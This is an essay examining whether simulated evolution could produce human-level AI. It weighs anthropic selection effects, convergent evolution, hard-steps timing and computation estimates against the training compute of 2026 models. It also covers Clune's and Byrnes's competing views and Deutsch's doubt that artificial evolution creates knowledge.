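AI laboratories help their searches by designing the learner, choosing the score and supplying most of the data. Biological evolution had no such help but still produced the human brain. In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects all managed before people did.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the argument for repeating evolution on a computer roughly as follows:

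1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human-level intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve.
3. Computers will before long be fast enough to carry out as much selection as evolution did.
4. So evolution on computers can produce human-level intelligence.

In a looser version of the argument, engineers may use any method, and evolution's success only suggests that the problem is not extremely difficult. This version doesn't require a computer as powerful as evolution, but it does require a separate reason to think engineers can do what evolution did, which the history of life can't provide.

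The first premise is true but narrower than it seems, because evolution produced a brain that can learn algebra but doesn't know any at birth. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the outer layer of the brain has more than 100 trillion connections. Even if many of those connections store no separate information, almost everything an adult knows must come from learning. Much of it comes from other people, who took thousands of years to work it out. A program that matched a newborn's brain would still need an education before it could do an expert's work.

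In addition, evolution selected for reproduction rather than expertise, so bacteria, worms and apes could each improve at their own level. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts this with an example from Stanley and Lehman, in which someone tries to breed intelligence from bacteria by keeping those that do best on IQ tests. Every organism would score zero until one was about as clever as a child.

### Observers always find that evolution succeeded

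The second premise is much less secure. Shulman and Bostrom imagine two kinds of universe. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent beings. In the other, evolving intelligence takes so much luck that it happens on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In both, everyone who wonders how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so finding ourselves on such a planet doesn't obviously tell us which kind of universe we live in.

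How much it tells us depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Suppose ten people come into existence if a fair coin lands heads, and 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up and have not yet seen your room number.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as everyone in the rooms. Heads and tails are still equally likely at first. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because only one person in 100 would be in those rooms after tails.

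The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers. Before you see your room number, this makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in the first ten rooms cancels this advantage, so heads and tails become equally likely.

The self-indication assumption favours, by a factor of up to 10^1000, the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because that hypothesis implies far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that hardly any biological evidence could overcome such a factor, and that the same assumption makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided this had a nonzero prior probability. Some philosophers accept this. To others, the assumption will seem to yield too strong a conclusion about biology without any biological evidence.

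If the group is all evolved intelligent beings, the self-sampling assumption gives no such boost, because every member comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however rare those planets are. The evidence then has to come from parts of the evolutionary record that our own existence didn't guarantee.

### Clever animals outside the human line

Because we exist, each step towards humans must have happened at least once, but nothing similar may have happened elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look at convergent evolution, in which separate lines of descent evolve the same ability.

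The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large brains, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem to have some sense of number.

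This is good evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck. If that had required a one-in-a-billion accident, it would be very surprising for it to have happened several times on one planet.

The evidence has gaps before and after that stretch. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible later. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved in many lines but all use proteins that the common ancestor already had.

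Only one lineage reached human-level intelligence. Octopus or crow brains may work in a way that can't be extended much further, just as a chess program can't be extended into a general reasoner. But the lack of a second case is weak evidence that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve. Humans became the dominant tool users and every other human-like species is extinct, so the first species to reach that level may usually prevent a second from doing so.

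### How many lucky steps there can have been

The timing of evolution gives a second kind of evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took a large part of the Earth's habitable period to appear. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion more. If intelligence typically evolved quickly, it should have appeared much earlier. If it typically takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it should appear on only a few planets, by luck, and usually late. Carter concluded that intelligence is probably rare.

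The same timing fits a handful of unlikely steps, but not hundreds. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than the whole habitable period. The chance of completing n hard steps within time t is proportional to t^n. Humans appeared after about 80% of the habitable period, so among planets that complete seven hard steps before that period ends, only 0.8^7, or 21%, do so as early as the Earth did. With 100 hard steps, the share would be about one in five billion.

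This doesn't show how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson gives the example of a person who has one hour to pick five locks. In the rare successful attempts, a lock that normally takes a million years opens after about as long as one that normally takes ten hours, because otherwise the attempt would have failed. Even a single step with odds of one in 10^1000 could not be detected from the timing.

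A search on a computer doesn't have to reproduce the origin of life or of complex cells, so hard steps there would not affect it. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step can have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Together with the evidence from crows and octopuses, this makes it fairly unlikely that getting from neurons to humans took many extremely improbable steps. One such step, perhaps near the end, remains possible.

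### The number of operations

The third premise, about computing power, is a problem for the argument. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a search for intelligence can skip everything before the first nervous systems but has to simulate every neuron since. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, they have 10^24 neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover all other animals. People hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

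The cost of simulating one neuron for one second ranges from about one operation, for models that treat many neurons as a unit, to about 10^10 for the most detailed models. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so the total comes to

10^25 neurons × 3 × 10^16 seconds × 1 to 10^10 operations = 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 operations.

Shulman and Bostrom express the computation required as the speed a machine would need to finish in a year, which they put at 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second. The upper figure agrees with the calculation above. The lower one seems to be a thousand times too small, since their own inputs give 10^34. The fastest computer of the time reached 10^16, and they judged that even a century of steady improvement would not close the gap.

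In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate for a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. The forecast used several "biological anchors", which are guesses at the computing needed based on what nature used. Epoch AI describes the evolution anchor as all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, which performs perhaps 10^4 operations a second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. That makes 10^25 operations a second. Over a billion years, which Cotra rounded to 10^16 seconds, the total is about 10^41. (The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives 10^45, which doesn't match this arithmetic.)

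Current models use far less computation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure and that some models used much less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

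| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain, from birth to age 32 | 10^24 |
| Training most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, simplest neurons | 3 × 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10^51 |

The first row assumes 10^15 operations a second, a rate Cotra used for the human brain. Cotra also had an anchor based on one lifetime, but set it at about 10^28 operations because the things people build are often less efficient than their natural counterparts.

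The evolution anchor is 10^15 times the Claude figure. A cluster that performs 10^26 operations in four months would take about 300 trillion years to perform 10^41.

### How much of evolution a search could skip

Cotra treated 10^41 as an upper bound, and there are good reasons to expect that a designed search would need much less. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which evolution was wasteful. It kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Contests between parasites and immune systems drove much of its selection. Intelligence often didn't help an animal reproduce, because a larger brain needs more food and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will soon be eaten gains little from learning. An engineer could avoid all of this. Nobody knows how much computation that would save, but Shulman and Bostrom write that it could be five, ten or 25 orders of magnitude (factors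 of ten).

A single improvement can be very large. Backpropagation, for example, is far more efficient than nudging each weight in turn. But 15 orders of magnitude is a lot to save, and savings on different parts of a search don't always multiply.

Some factors would also raise the total. The estimates cover only neurons, but a simulation would also need the bodies, weather, food and predators that nature supplied. Simulating all of that in full physical detail would take an infeasible amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom think such detail is unnecessary and that an artificial environment built to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. This seems right, but somebody would then have to design the environment, and the search would no longer simply repeat what worked before. And if human intelligence needed great luck to evolve, one simulated Earth would not be enough.

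Forecasts of AI progress turned out not to depend much on what evolution shows or how much computation repeating it would take. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the main error in Cotra's forecast, which centred on the 2050s, to the assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. The actual rate was about 200%, a threefold gain. At that rate, a 10^15-fold gain in efficiency would take 31 years. But these gains are in training networks on data, and there is no reason to expect simulated evolution to have become more efficient at the same rate.

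### Why 10^26 and 10^41 don't compare cleanly

These two figures measure different things, so they don't show that gradient descent is a million billion times as efficient as evolution.

The evolution anchor covers every animal that ever had a neuron, while the Claude figure covers only the training of one finished model. That figure leaves out earlier models, failed experiments, and the computing that researchers used to choose between methods, all of which are part of the search. If these used 1,000 times as much computation as the final run, the search would have used 10^29 operations, still 10^12 times fewer than the evolution anchor.

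A larger omission from the training computation is the thinking that produced the human text in the training data. Roughly 10^11 people have ever lived. If each had thought for 32 years at 10^15 operations a second, together they would have performed 10^35 operations. This is a generous upper bound on the thinking behind everything people have written, and it is a billion times the computation in a 10^26-operation training run. Evolution also produced the writers' brains, so a model that learns from their text is learning from the results of the process that took 10^41 operations.

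People also supplied the methods, including the network design, gradient descent and the idea of predicting text. Kaplan attributes the low training figures to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Until recently, nearly all of that progress came from human research.

So the Claude figure is good evidence that nobody has to repeat evolution to build a very capable system while human writing and methods are available. It is not an estimate of how much computation the search would take without them, which could be close to 10^41 or many orders of magnitude lower.

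### What should the search look for?

Clune, who helped to create POET, the system that evolves obstacle courses, draws on evolution to contrast two routes to general AI. On what he calls the manual path, researchers invent building blocks of intelligence, such as kinds of memory and attention, one at a time, and some group must eventually combine dozens or hundreds of them. The alternative is an "AI-generating algorithm", which starts from very little and learns as much as possible for itself. It would search for the network's design, the learning algorithm, and the environments in which to learn.

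One of Clune's reasons is that researchers spent decades writing programs to pick out edges and textures in pictures, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features did better. He expects the same to happen with learning methods themselves. His other reason is that evolution produced intelligence, which he says makes this "the only approach that we are certain can work". The selection effect weakens that claim, because if evolution produced intelligence on only one planet in 10^1000, a second attempt would almost certainly fail.

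Clune accepts that evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation, so the research problem is to find which of its ingredients matter and reproduce them with less computation. He considers generating environments the hardest part. In one early experiment, his group trained one network to produce training images for another. The images looked like nonsense to people, yet the second network learned to read handwritten digits from them four times as fast as from real examples. That search had a definite target, but Clune doubts that targets will help with general intelligence. He prefers a search that keeps producing new challenges, as evolution did when gazelles made cheetahs possible.

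Byrnes thinks evolution is the wrong comparison. In his preferred analogy, the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and the adult mind corresponds to the trained system. Evolution corresponds to the engineers, who would design the learning algorithm and leave only its contents to be learned. He points out that the Wright brothers studied soaring birds but designed their aircraft without an evolutionary search.

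His main argument is that automatic search suits programs like image classifiers better than it suits learning algorithms. An image classifier takes little compute to run, so a search can test it millions of times, and it is too complicated for anyone to write by hand. A learning algorithm may need weeks on a large computer to show what it can do, but its principles can be quite simple. If each candidate takes a month to test, a search that keeps the better of two every month gets at most 12 bits of information a year. An engineer who looks at why a candidate failed learns much more from each test.

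Byrnes adds that a learner found by blind search would run slowly. If it needed to sort a list and nobody had planned for that, it would have to sort by multiplying matrices, which would be vastly slower than running ordinary code on the same chip.

As of December 2026, Byrnes had been right that people would design the main learning algorithms. People invented the transformer and chose to train it by gradient descent on text. Automated search has found some good learning rules, such as Oh and colleagues' rule for reinforcement learning, but no leading language model is known to have come from an evolutionary search for a learning algorithm.

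Byrnes was less successful in predicting what training would produce. He doubted that a finished model could keep extending its understanding without further changes to its weights, and expected that an advanced system would have to keep learning as it worked, as people do. He called this the weakest part of his case. But the model behind OpenAI's October manuscripts worked out new mathematics, usually from a single prompt, using a method that gradient descent had found. The objection that such a model has limited memory is still partly valid, since agents rely on written notes to continue long projects. The inefficiency of running everything as matrix multiplication matters less than he expected, because a model that needs to sort a list can write a sorting program.

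Clune's argument has held up about as well. The manual path has needed far fewer separate inventions than his list suggested, because one network trained on text acquired many abilities that he thought researchers might have to build or search for one by one. Human writing supplied much of the training that he expected to come from generated environments. But he also expected the manual path to lead in the near and middle term, so its lead in 2026 doesn't refute him.

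Both arguments also assumed a fairly clear distinction between human design and automated search, which AI agents now blur. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly used to build their successors. These systems do part of the engineering that Byrnes described, a situation closer to Clune's forecast.

It is unclear how much of the past year's speed-up in Anthropic's research came from AI. According to Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes 80% of it to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below 50%, because Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. Outsiders can't easily check either figure, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence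 that METR found most informative.

### Has artificial evolution created any knowledge?

The physicist David Deutsch raised a more basic doubt in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. When a simulated robot evolves a way of walking, he argued, the knowledge of how to walk may have come from the programmers, with evolution only filling in a few details. The programmers chose the robot's body, wrote a language with convenient instructions for moving its legs, and adjusted the experiment until it worked.

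Deutsch proposed a test that removes most of this help. An experimenter starts with a robot that is physically able to walk, fills its program memory with random numbers, lets random errors change the contents, and keeps the versions that walk better. Nobody may supply a special language or improve the set-up along the way. Any useful language would have to evolve along with the programs written in it, as the genetic code presumably did. If the robot learned to walk, Deutsch would accept that he was wrong.

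The best-known experiments don't meet this standard. In Avida, people wrote the self-copying ancestor, chose the instructions and rewarded the simpler functions. AutoML-Zero started from empty programs, which is closer to what Deutsch asked for, but its designers supplied operations such as matrix multiplication, and people already knew the method it found.

AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices that nobody knew, so nobody can have put it into the system. If knowledge means a working solution that no person had, then a search has created knowledge. But a language model trained on human code made the edits, so the variation was not blind, and the result doesn't show that mutation and selection alone could have found the method.

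The proofs of 2026 do not affect Deutsch's doubt, because the models that produced them learned from people. None of these systems started from anything as simple as a memory full of random numbers. Biological evolution is still the only search known to have reached human-level intelligence from so little, and it had a whole planet and about four billion years.
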